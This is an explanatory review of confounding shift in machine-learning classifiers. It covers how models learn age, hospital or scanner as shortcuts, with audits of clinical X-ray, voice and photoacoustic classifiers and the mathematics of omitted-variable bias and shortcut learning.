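# Confounding shift: why classifiers learn from age, site and other confounders, and how methods built to resist this perform

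## What a confounder is to a classifier, and what changes at deployment

Confounding shift is a change between a classifier's training and its use in how a label, such as a diagnosis, relates to a background variable, such as a patient's age or hospital. Classifiers often learn to detect the background variable along with the disease, and sometimes instead of it. This goes unnoticed as long as the relation holds, but when it changes, accuracy can fall below chance. Most of the work on the problem concerns text and medical images, and the proposed remedies range from a causal inference formula to new loss functions.

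### Inputs, labels and coefficients

A classifier is a function that takes measurements and returns a category. The measurements, or features, make up the input X, such as the pixels of a scan or the words of a clinical note. The category is the label Y, for instance 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes the standard way to find such a function. One starts from examples with known X and Y (the training data), chooses a loss function that measures how far each prediction is from the truth, and searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the lowest average loss. This ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it does not correct for confounders.

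A flexible function can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so its error on them underestimates its error on new examples. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as test data. Usually they split one pool at random, so the training and test data share any peculiarities of that pool. Collecting the test data separately is a better check, but Dockès and colleagues warn that it is not conclusive. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every dataset.

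Much of the evidence on confounding shift comes from one simple model, the logistic classifier. It has one weight, or coefficient, for each feature, plus a constant called the bias, and it adds up the weighted features, as Tsvetkov (2022), in *Logistic Regression*, sets out for students of language processing. A fixed curve then turns the sum into a probability:

P(Y=1|X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)))

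A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and a positive sum favours label 1. With text, each feature may record whether a given word occurs in the document. Each word then has its own coefficient, so one can look up which words push a prediction towards "disease".

### The confounder of causal inference and the confounder of prediction

The term "confounder" was used in epidemiology before it was applied to classifiers. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a study of how chronic kidney disease affects mortality. Age raises the risk of kidney disease and, separately, the risk of death. An unadjusted comparison of death rates between people with and without the disease therefore mixes the effect of the disease with the effect of age. Age is a confounder because it is a common cause of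 the exposure (kidney disease) and the outcome (death), and the investigator has to adjust for it to isolate the disease's effect.

*Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* describes the aim of prediction as identifying who has a condition or will develop it, regardless of causality. Dockès and colleagues point out that a raised body temperature is clinically useful whether it is a cause or a consequence of a disorder. For a classifier, a confounder Z is a variable, such as age or site, that is associated with both the input X and the label Y. The goal is not to estimate an effect of X on Y. Whether prediction requires any adjustment for confounders is disputed.

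Ding and colleagues apply the kidney example to clinical notes from two sources. The source of the note corresponds to age, the words to kidney disease, and a record of drug abuse to death. The two sources differ in their language and in how often their notes record drug abuse. The rate is 41.1% in notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 19.8% in discharge notes from the intensive care database MIMIC-III. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by recognising where a note came from.

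The input usually contains only traces of the confounder, such as an acronym characteristic of one hospital (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *DeconDTN-Toolkit*). Such a trace is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A stable feature has the same relation to the label across settings. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction and notes that a stable feature sometimes determines the label completely, as hair colour does when the task is to name the hair colour in a photograph. In images of skin lesions, the stable feature is the lesion's appearance. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the marks that clinicians draw around lesions that worry them. These marks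 are associated with malignancy, but marking habits differ between institutions and doctors.

Researchers use these terms loosely. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" all name the same phenomenon. It is still useful to distinguish the confounder, which is the hospital, from the shortcut, which is the acronym.

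### Why a fixed relation does little harm

Suppose that some part T of the input, such as the acronym, tells us about the label only by way of the confounder. Tan and colleagues show that a prediction from T then breaks into two factors, which one multiplies and sums over the values z of the confounder:

P(Y|T) = Σ P(Y|Z=z) · P(Z=z|T)

How well an acronym predicts the label depends on how common the label is at the hospital and how strongly the acronym indicates that hospital. If both are the same at deployment as in training, the acronym is valid evidence. A note from a source where 41% of notes record drug abuse is more likely to record it than a note from a source where 20% do, so a classifier that ignored the source would lose useful information.

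Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, also conclude that accuracy should suffer little if the confounder's influence is consistent from training to test. They suspect that this is why people who build text classifiers so seldom think about confounders. Their conclusion applies only to average accuracy, however. Even when nothing has shifted, the acronym worsens the prediction for a patient who doesn't fit the pattern because they have drug abuse on record at the low-rate hospital.

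### The smoking example

Landeiro and Culotta imagine a classifier that infers from people's tweets whether they smoke. Through some quirk of data collection, 90% of the women in the training data smoke and 50% of the men do. Words that women use more often than men will get high positive coefficients. Among the new users the classifier is applied to, 10% of the women smoke and, as before, 50% of the men do.

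A simplified version of the example shows how much accuracy can fall. Suppose there are as many women as men and the tweets reveal only gender, so the classifier has a single feature, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. In the training data, the log-odds of smoking among men are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the bias is zero. Among women they are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, which is the coefficient. The classifier labels every woman a smoker, which is right for 90% of them, and can only guess for men, so its training accuracy is 70%. On the new users, it is right for 10% of the women and half of the men, so its accuracy falls to 30%. The coefficient that would fit the new users is ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2.

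Real tweets contain more than clues to gender. Some people also write about cigarettes, and a classifier that relied on those words would keep much of its accuracy at deployment. The size of the drop depends on how the classifier's coefficients are divided between words about cigarettes and words that indicate gender.

In this example, the overall share of smokers also drops, from 70% to 30% if there are equal numbers of men and women. Landeiro and Culotta hold such totals fixed in their experiments. One of their illustrations concerns Twitter users in New York and Los Angeles. In both the training and the test data, half the users live in each city and half are men. The share of men who live in New York rises from 30% in training to 90% at test, so the share of women who live there must fall from 70% to 10%. A classifier that learned to predict city from gender alone would be right 70% of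 the time in training and 10% of the time at test.

### Confounding shift among other kinds of shift

Landeiro and Culotta define confounding shift as occurring when a confounder Z influences both X and Y, and P(Y|Z), the label's distribution given the confounder, differs between training and test data. Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift when Z is the source of the data, such as the hospital. The table compares confounding shift with related kinds of shift, using Butler and colleagues' definitions of covariate, label and concept shift and Tan and colleagues' definition of subpopulation shift.

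| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The label's distribution given the input | A model built on younger patients serves older ones |
| Label shift | The overall rate of the label | The inputs' distribution given the label | A disease is more common at another hospital, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The label's distribution given the input | The mix of inputs | A new treatment protocol changes the outcome for similar patients |
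| Subpopulation shift | The mix of confounder values | Inputs and labels within each value | More of the notes come from one of two known hospitals |
| Transfer to an unseen site | The site, which is absent from training | Ideally, the label's distribution given the input | A third hospital adopts the model |
| Confounding shift | The label's distribution at each confounder value | The set of confounder values, and possibly the overall rates of label and confounder | One of two known hospitals changes which patients it samples |

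These distinctions matter because a correction for one kind of shift may not help with another. Label shift is among the easier cases. Dockès and colleagues note that Bayes' rule can adjust the predicted probabilities to the new overall rate without retraining. In the two-city example, the overall rate stays the same, so that correction would change no predictions. A common method for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new patients. This assumes that the same input still implies the same label, which is false under confounding shift. With gender as the only feature, the inputs also have the same distribution in both datasets, so a hospital that monitored inputs and label rates for drift would detect none.

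The two-city case is a concept shift under the classical scheme. Butler and colleagues object that this scheme sorts shifts by their statistical signature and ignores their causes. A change in P(Y|X) can come from a changed mechanism, a confounder or selective recording, and each needs a different fix. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a real case in which the relation itself changed. COVID-19 made fever a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis at one US hospital. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital withdrew the alert algorithm. In the smoking example, by contrast, smokers write as they always did, and only the mix of women and men among them has changed.

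Confounding shift is distinct from transfer to an unseen site. It can occur at the same hospitals that supplied the training data, so good performance at new hospitals does not show that a method can handle it. Similar names can also refer to different problems. Butler and colleagues use "confounder shift" to mean a change in how often each value of a hidden confounder occurs, a problem Prashant and Ribeiro (2024) also study in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*. *When Shift Happens* (2025) uses "hidden confounding shift" for changes in unrecorded confounders. Confounding shift as Landeiro and Culotta define it can occur even when the confounder's own distribution stays the same.

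### How the relation comes to change

Sampling is probably the most mundane cause. Ding and colleagues think the gap between 41.1% and 19.8% in the two sets of clinical notes likely reflects how each set was sampled and has little to do with the patients. Tan and colleagues describe two ways such rates could change after training. In the first, a site that had deliberately sought out notes mentioning substance abuse returns to its ordinary flow of patients. Its rate drops, and the classifier overestimates it. The second concerns conversations about the goals of end-of-life care. The training data include many notes by palliative care specialists, who often record such conversations. Later, the palliative care service begins screening patients at random, while the other source opens a wing for intensive care planning. The classifier then overestimates the rate at the palliative care service,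 where it has fallen, and underestimates it at the other source, where it has risen.

Changes in referral can also cause confounding shift. Butler and colleagues observe that hospital patients have often been referred by a general practitioner and are sicker than patients in primary care. If referral rules change for only one age group, the rate of disease among hospital patients changes only in that group, and age becomes the confounder. Screening policy can have the same effect. Butler and colleagues cite lung cancer screening that covers people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked. Extending it to other ages and to people who have never smoked would find tumours earlier, in patients who have lost less weight, and would change how often people of a given age are diagnosed.

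Chance can also create a relation between Y and Z. Landeiro and Culotta point out that labels are expensive, so training sets tend to be small, and a small set may show a relation that the wider population lacks. For example, if half the notes at each of two hospitals are positive and we sample 20 notes from each, the share of positive notes will differ by 20 percentage points or more in roughly one such sample in four. A larger sample fixes this problem, but it does not correct a biased recruitment policy, as Dockès and colleagues stress, because more data from the same sources repeat the same bias.

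### Measures of performance

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate the usual measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and classed a woman as high risk if her estimated probability was at least 10%.

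- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, here 79%.
- Precision is the share of true positives among the cases it flags: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that it flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.82.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; it is 0.5 for a useless model, 1 for a perfect one and 0.91 for ADNEX.
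- AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds, here 0.89.
- Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in whichever combination of label and confounder the classifier handles worst.

AUPRC depends on how common the positive label is, so its values are not comparable between datasets with different positive rates. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also shows that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive labels are more frequent, and a confounder creates such subgroups.

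*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) calls worst-group accuracy the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations. This measure can reveal a shortcut before any shift takes place. The gender-only smoking classifier is 70% accurate on its training data, but it is wrong about every woman who does not smoke, so its worst-group accuracy is already zero. Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the confounder's value for every test case.

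## Audits of clinical classifiers: how much age and site explain

A classifier can reach a high AUC by learning the disease, the confounder or some of each. Researchers audit trained classifiers to try to find out which, usually with data they already hold. The simplest tool is a baseline that predicts the label from the confounder alone. Researchers also restrict the test to patients with similar values of the confounder, match cases and controls on it, or try to predict it from the model's internal features.

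### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Hospitals can differ widely in how often their X-rays show pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three US hospital systems. The rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's images were also labelled more liberally, because a report counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

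A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. Zech and colleagues also built a confounder-only baseline that ranked images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and its AUC was 0.861. When a ranking has only two levels, the AUC is the average of the share of positive images ranked high and the share of negative images ranked low. In the full data, 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones came from NIH, which gives an AUC of about 0.86.

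Knowing which hospital a patient attended does not help rank patients within that hospital. Within a single hospital, the network's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It was 0.815 in Indiana, but the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

The network could easily have recognised the hospital. A second network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue but hardly necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A classifier built for a single hospital could also learn from such clues. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans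 from its emergency department scans without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the rates at the individual hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. Using the hospital as a shortcut to predict pneumonia raised scores on the internal test, so the classifiers that did best there did worst in Indiana.

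The early COVID-19 classifiers were a more extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, replicated how several teams had assembled their training data. All 408 positive images came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and all 112,120 negative images came from NIH. A confounder-only baseline would score a perfect 1 on such data. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. According to Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), techniques that mitigate weaker associations do not work when the association is perfect.

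DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a second dataset from a single region of Spain, which they expected to be cleaner. Networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. When tested on the other dataset, their AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, a loss of roughly half their margin over the chance level of 0.5. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when the Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling does not explain it.

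Maps of the most influential pixels pointed to left-right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders, as well as to the lungs. Such maps are only suggestive, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. When they pasted the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a rise in probability from about one in a million to one half. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

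The remaining external performance may also depend on shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If these are related to COVID-19 status in the same way in both, a network that relies on them will also perform well on the external test. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

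### Age in the Bridge2AI voice recordings

Parkinson disease affects control of the voice, so speech could be used to screen for it. Ageing also lowers the pitch of the voice and makes it less steady. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) audited the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection of recordings from 833 people at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The Parkinson analysis included 106 people with the disease, whose mean age was 72.3, and 147 controls, whose mean age was 44.8. The dementia analysis included 73 people with dementia, whose mean age was 74.9, and almost the same controls.

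Shukla and colleagues selected eight of the dataset's speech tasks, including holding a vowel, reading a passage and describing a picture. They fine-tuned an audio spectrogram transformer, a neural network with 86.4 million parameters whose input is an image of sound frequencies over time. They divided the participants into five groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other four, so that everyone received a prediction from a model that had not trained on their voice. Each person's score was the average over their recordings.

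The confounder-only baseline was a logistic regression on age, with the same five groups. Its AUC for Parkinson disease was 0.875, against 0.843 for the audio model. For dementia, it was 0.905 against 0.895. Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.36 and 0.75), but this does not prove that the two methods are equally good. The two results are not independent, since both use the same young control group. Sex explained little, with an AUC of 0.543 for Parkinson disease.

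A strong baseline shows only that a classifier could have reached its score through age. Averaging the audio model's predictions with those of a regression on age and sex raised the AUC for Parkinson disease to 0.924, which suggests that the model had also learned something other than age. If it had merely estimated age from the voice, the recordings should have added nothing once the true age was included.

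Restriction can isolate the signal that does not come from age. It involves recomputing both AUCs using only people in an age band where cases and controls have similar ages. If the band is narrow enough, the age-only AUC falls to about 0.5, and any performance above 0.5 by the audio model must come from something other than age. Between ages 60 and 80, the mean ages of cases and controls differed by only 1.4 years. In that band, the age-only AUC for Parkinson disease was 0.568, and the audio model's was 0.787.

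That model had still trained on the full, confounded cohort, so Shukla and colleagues trained a new one on the 129 people aged 60 to 80 and obtained an AUC of 0.798. This is weak support, because the network had hundreds of thousands of parameters per participant and its AUC varied from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five groups.

| Participants in the Parkinson test | Number | Audio model AUC | Age-only AUC |
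|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete data | 252 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Ages 55–85 | 151 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| Ages 60–80 | 129 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Ages 60–80, model retrained on this group | 129 | 0.798 | 0.555 |
| US only, all ages | 191 | 0.779 | not reported |
| US only, ages 60–80 | 84 | 0.726 | not reported |
| US only, ages 60–80, matched on age and sex | 56 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

### The Canadian participants and matching

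Recording site was also a confounder. All 62 Canadians in the Parkinson cohort had the disease, and all 70 in the dementia cohort had dementia, so any trace of a Canadian clinic in a recording, such as its microphone or room acoustics, identified a case with certainty. Restricting the age range cannot remove this confounder. Shukla and colleagues dropped the Canadians, and among the 84 remaining people aged 60 to 80 the audio model's AUC was 0.726. They consider this the least confounded estimate the dataset allows. The model's margin over chance (an AUC of 0.5) was about two-thirds of its original margin.

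Shukla and colleagues went a step beyond restriction by matching cases to controls within the US group aged 60 to 80. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of being a case from age and sex alone (the propensity score), then paired each case with the control whose score was closest. They left out cases with no close match, which kept 28 of the 39, and evaluated the audio model's existing predictions on the pairs. The age-only AUC was 0.504, near chance, as expected after successful matching, and the audio model's was 0.760. Matching changed only the test data, so the model kept whatever it had learned from the full cohort.

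With 28 pairs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.628 to 0.877, so the differences between 0.726, 0.760 and 0.787 are too small to interpret. All three are below 0.843, but they are probably still slightly too high. Shukla and colleagues chose when to stop training using the same held-out group on which they reported results, which favours the audio model but not the age baseline. The data also record only the country, so differences among the four US sites remain uncorrected.

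For dementia, the audio model had an AUC of 0.809 between ages 60 and 80, compared with 0.598 for age alone. The difference could come from a signal in the voice, but the model may instead have learned to recognise the country, because all 45 controls in that age band were American and only two of the 50 cases were. No subset of the data can rule out this second explanation.

Shukla and colleagues also found two problems unrelated to age bands. When they used all the speech tasks in the dataset instead of the selected eight, the AUC for Parkinson disease rose to 0.942. They suspect that the pattern of completed and missing tasks revealed participants' age and condition. When they applied the original models to an earlier release of the dataset, in which the same people's recordings had been processed differently, the AUC fell to 0.618. Part of that fall may be because they normalised the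 older files with statistics from the newer ones.

At a training event in 2025, participants with no background in voice research noticed the age problem within hours. Yet Shukla and colleagues surveyed 13 published studies of voice and Parkinson disease and found that only seven gave the ages of both cases and controls, and none reported a demographic baseline or an age-restricted test. They propose that every such study report all three.

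### Reading the confounder from the model's features

The tools so far examine a classifier's predictions, but one can also examine the features it computes to make them. A neural network for images turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer combines these numbers into a prediction. To test whether the representation encodes age, one freezes the trained network and replaces its final layer with a new one fitted to predict age from the same numbers. If the new layer does better than guessing the average age every time, the representation encodes age.

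In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks on NIH chest X-rays to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and then measured how accurately age could be predicted from those networks. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion classifiers had therefore learned some information about age, even though they weren't trained to predict it.

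A network can encode age without relying on it to predict effusion, because the layer that makes the prediction can give no weight to the combination of numbers that reveals age. Ageing changes the anatomy that an X-ray shows, so a network that describes the chest well will encode age incidentally. Even relying on age is not always an error, since age alters the risk of many diseases. Brown and colleagues call the use of age a shortcut only when it makes the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance.

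Brown and colleagues therefore vary how strongly the network encodes age and measure how its errors change, a method they call ShorT (for shortcut testing). During training, the network has a second output that predicts age. Strengthening the training signal from this output makes the network's representation encode age more clearly, and reversing the signal erases age from it. They trained 125 networks this way, using 25 signal strengths and five random starting points for each.

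For each network, they measured the error in predicting age from the frozen representation. They also measured how much the classifier's true and false positive rates changed with the patient's age, which they call separation. If networks that encode age more clearly also have more uneven error rates, the unevenness probably comes from a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues then varied the link between age and effusion in the training data. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average only three years older than those without it (51.3 against 48.2). The researchers widened the gap to 11.2 years by dropping some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. In a third version, the two groups had nearly identical age distributions. They changed no images or labels, and all three versions still contained old and young patients with and without effusion.

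The rank correlation between age error and separation was −0.224 with the original data, −0.668 with the biased data and 0.116 with the balanced data, the last not significantly different from zero. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut here, because a larger age error means that the network encodes age more weakly. Average AUC was slightly higher with the biased data (0.901, against 0.882 with the original and 0.883 with the balanced data), so the shortcut could not be detected from AUC, even though the biased networks' error rates were far more uneven across ages.

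The clearest evidence that encoding age is different from relying on it comes from networks whose representations predicted age with similar error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Measuring how well the representations predicted age would not have distinguished the two groups.

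In the data for a skin disease classifier, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The network encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on these differences (correlation −0.177, P = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Other possible causes include the condition looking different at different ages and labels varying in quality. However, the correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. Brown and colleagues also say that ShorT tests only whether a shortcut is present and does not measure its strength or impact.

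Newer software applies many tests of this kind at once, and the tests often disagree. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors on the representations of seven image models given chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Six or seven detectors flagged age, depending on the model. But three of the 13 also reported a shortcut every time they were run on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, only three or four flagged age. An audit that looks for a confounder in a representation therefore needs a control that contains no confounder.

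### Device fingerprints in photoacoustic images

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether using scanners of the same model rules out confounding by site. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, which can show, for instance, how much oxygen the blood carries. The four scanners differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors. Two of them had scanned the calves of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease and 142 healthy volunteers.

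Bender and colleagues first corrected the images for the known faults. The visible differences shrank, but a network still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. With all the laser wavelengths, it reached an AUC of 0.98 on patches of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77. Bender and colleagues think this difference in difficulty made the network likely to use the scanner as a shortcut, even when the scanner was only weakly related to the disease.

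They then trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people. Each set had 48 patients and 48 healthy volunteers, with 48 people from each of two scanners. The sets differed only in how strongly scanner and disease were associated, which they measured with the phi coefficient φ. In this design, φ is the number of patients on scanner 1 minus the number on scanner 2, divided by 48. It is 0 when each scanner has 24 patients and 1 when scanner 1 has all 48.

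A classifier trained with φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger association. Its AUC fell steadily as the association in the test data weakened and then changed direction. The classifier trained with φ = 0 performed about equally well throughout. Bias was evident even at φ = ±0.25, which corresponds to 30 patients on one scanner and 18 on the other. Small studies could easily have this imbalance by chance. At the extremes, the classifiers' predictions depended on the scanner alone.

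The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so part of the fingerprint may reflect the version and not the individual machine. The test set was also small, at 64 people, but the effect recurred with a second type of network.

### From a detected shortcut to an expected loss

A hospital cannot learn from most of these audits how much accuracy a classifier that uses a shortcut would lose if referral patterns changed. The confounder-only baseline describes the dataset and would be the same for any classifier. Restriction and matching estimate performance where age carries almost no information. Under a confounding shift, however, age can become misleading, and performance may then be worse than on matched pairs. A test at another hospital measures a loss, but that loss combines the effects of different patients, machines and labels. The Indiana X-rays, for example, all came from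 outpatients.

Bender and colleagues come closest, because they recorded how often the classifier was right for patients and for healthy people on each scanner. If the people within these four groups stay the same and only the groups' sizes change, one can calculate performance at any φ. With equal totals,

sensitivity(φ) = (1+φ)/2 · TPR₁ + (1−φ)/2 · TPR₂

specificity(φ) = (1−φ)/2 · TNR₁ + (1+φ)/2 · TNR₂

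where TPR is the share of patients that the classifier detects on a scanner and TNR is the share of healthy people that it clears. Suppose it detects 90% of patients on scanner 1 and 60% on scanner 2, and clears 60% of healthy people on scanner 1 and 90% on scanner 2. At φ = 0.5, sensitivity and specificity are both 82.5%. At φ = −0.5, both are 67.5%.

The calculation requires enough people in every group, and confounded datasets tend to have few or no people in some groups. Bender and colleagues had only 16 test participants per group, so their rates are imprecise. In the Bridge2AI data, only four of the 106 people with Parkinson disease were outside the ages of 55 to 85, and there were no Canadian controls, so nobody can use these recordings to estimate how the audio model would perform on younger patients or how many healthy Canadians it would label as ill.

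## Why training favours a confounder: the mathematical explanations

In two situations, ordinary training can produce a classifier that relies on a confounder. In the first, the confounder carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses it, and training works as intended. In the second, a stable feature fully determines the label, so the confounder is redundant, yet training still produces a classifier that relies on it.

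### When the confounder adds information

Landeiro and Culotta start from a formula that social scientists use to work out what happens to a coefficient when a regression leaves out a confounder. Suppose that the label y depends on a feature x and a confounder z, and that z is also related to x:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ

Here ε and τ are random errors. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the regression of y on x alone:

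y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ)

The coefficient of x has changed from β₁ to β₁ + β₂δ₁. The difference, β₂δ₁, is the omitted-variable bias. It is the product of the confounder's link to the label (β₂) and its link to the feature (δ₁), so it is zero if either link is zero.

In the smoking example, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, so β₂ is 0.4. Suppose there are as many women as men, and that 75% of women and 25% of men use a certain word that has nothing to do with smoking. Then 75% of the people who use the word are women, compared with 25% of those who don't, so δ₁ is 0.5. The word's coefficient β₁ should be zero, but a regression without gender gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Among the new users, 10% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so β₂ is −0.4 and the same regression would give the word a coefficient of −0.2.

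A social scientist would treat the 0.2 as an error because using the word has no effect on smoking. But it is correct for prediction as long as the data don't shift, because 80% of people who use the word are smokers, compared with 60% of those who don't. The formula is exact for linear regression but only a guide for logistic regression.

Tan and colleagues' earlier formula for a hospital's acronym T, P(Y|T) = Σ P(Y|Z=z) · P(Z=z|T), contains a similar product but does not assume linearity. It follows from the law of total probability, because the acronym carries no information about the label among notes from a single hospital. They call P(Z|T), the probability of each source given the acronym, the "inference mechanism", and P(Y|Z), the label rate at each source, the "provenance mechanism".

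When the confounder has two values, the two formulas agree. Both give the change in predicted probability when T is present as the difference in label rates between the sources, multiplied by how much T changes the probability of each source. In the smoking example, these factors are again 0.4 and 0.5.

Confounding shift changes the provenance mechanism but can leave the inference mechanism intact. A classifier may therefore still identify every hospital correctly but apply an outdated rate to it. The more reliably it identifies the hospital, the more the outdated rate affects its prediction. If the rates at two hospitals differ by 20 percentage points, a clue that identifies the hospital with certainty moves the prediction by the full 20 points, while a weaker clue moves it by less.

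The decomposition leaves out the part of the input that depends on the label, such as the appearance of the lungs. Bayes' rule shows how this evidence combines with knowledge of the hospital. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, at both hospitals. A patient with the shadow then has an 84% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% probability at NIH. A predictor that ignores the hospital cannot get both probabilities right. If the shadow never occurred without pneumonia, the probability would be 100% at either hospital, and knowing the hospital would not improve the prediction for these patients.

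### A task in which the shortcut is redundant

Puli and colleagues ask why classifiers use shortcuts even in such cases, where the stable feature alone could bring the training loss to zero. They constructed a task simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of 300 numbers:

- The shortcut is 10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples.
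- The stable feature is always equal to the label.
- The remaining 298 numbers are random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 more in which the association was reversed, so that the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the stable feature would be right every time. After 50,000 passes through the data, theirs classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. The training loss was about one billionth, so training had not got stuck at a poor solution.

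Puli and colleagues divide the examples into a shortcut group, where the shortcut matches the label, and a leftover group, where it does not. On new examples, the classifier was about 90% accurate in the shortcut group and 30% accurate in the leftover group. The shortcut gives the wrong label for leftover examples, so the classifier could not have used it to get the ones in the training set right. It had fitted weights to the noise in those particular examples, which does not help it classify new ones.

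These two accuracies also imply that the classifier would be right about 84% of the time on new data with the original association. Relying on a redundant shortcut therefore lowers accuracy even without a shift, whereas relying on an informative confounder raises accuracy until the association changes.

The usual remedy for overfitting, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, did not solve the problem. In a version of the task with 800 numbers per input, a very small penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties lowered it. Puli and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours the shortcut because its values are ten times as large as the stable feature's, so a small weight on it has a large effect. A neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units also failed, with test accuracy below 40% after 40,000 passes.

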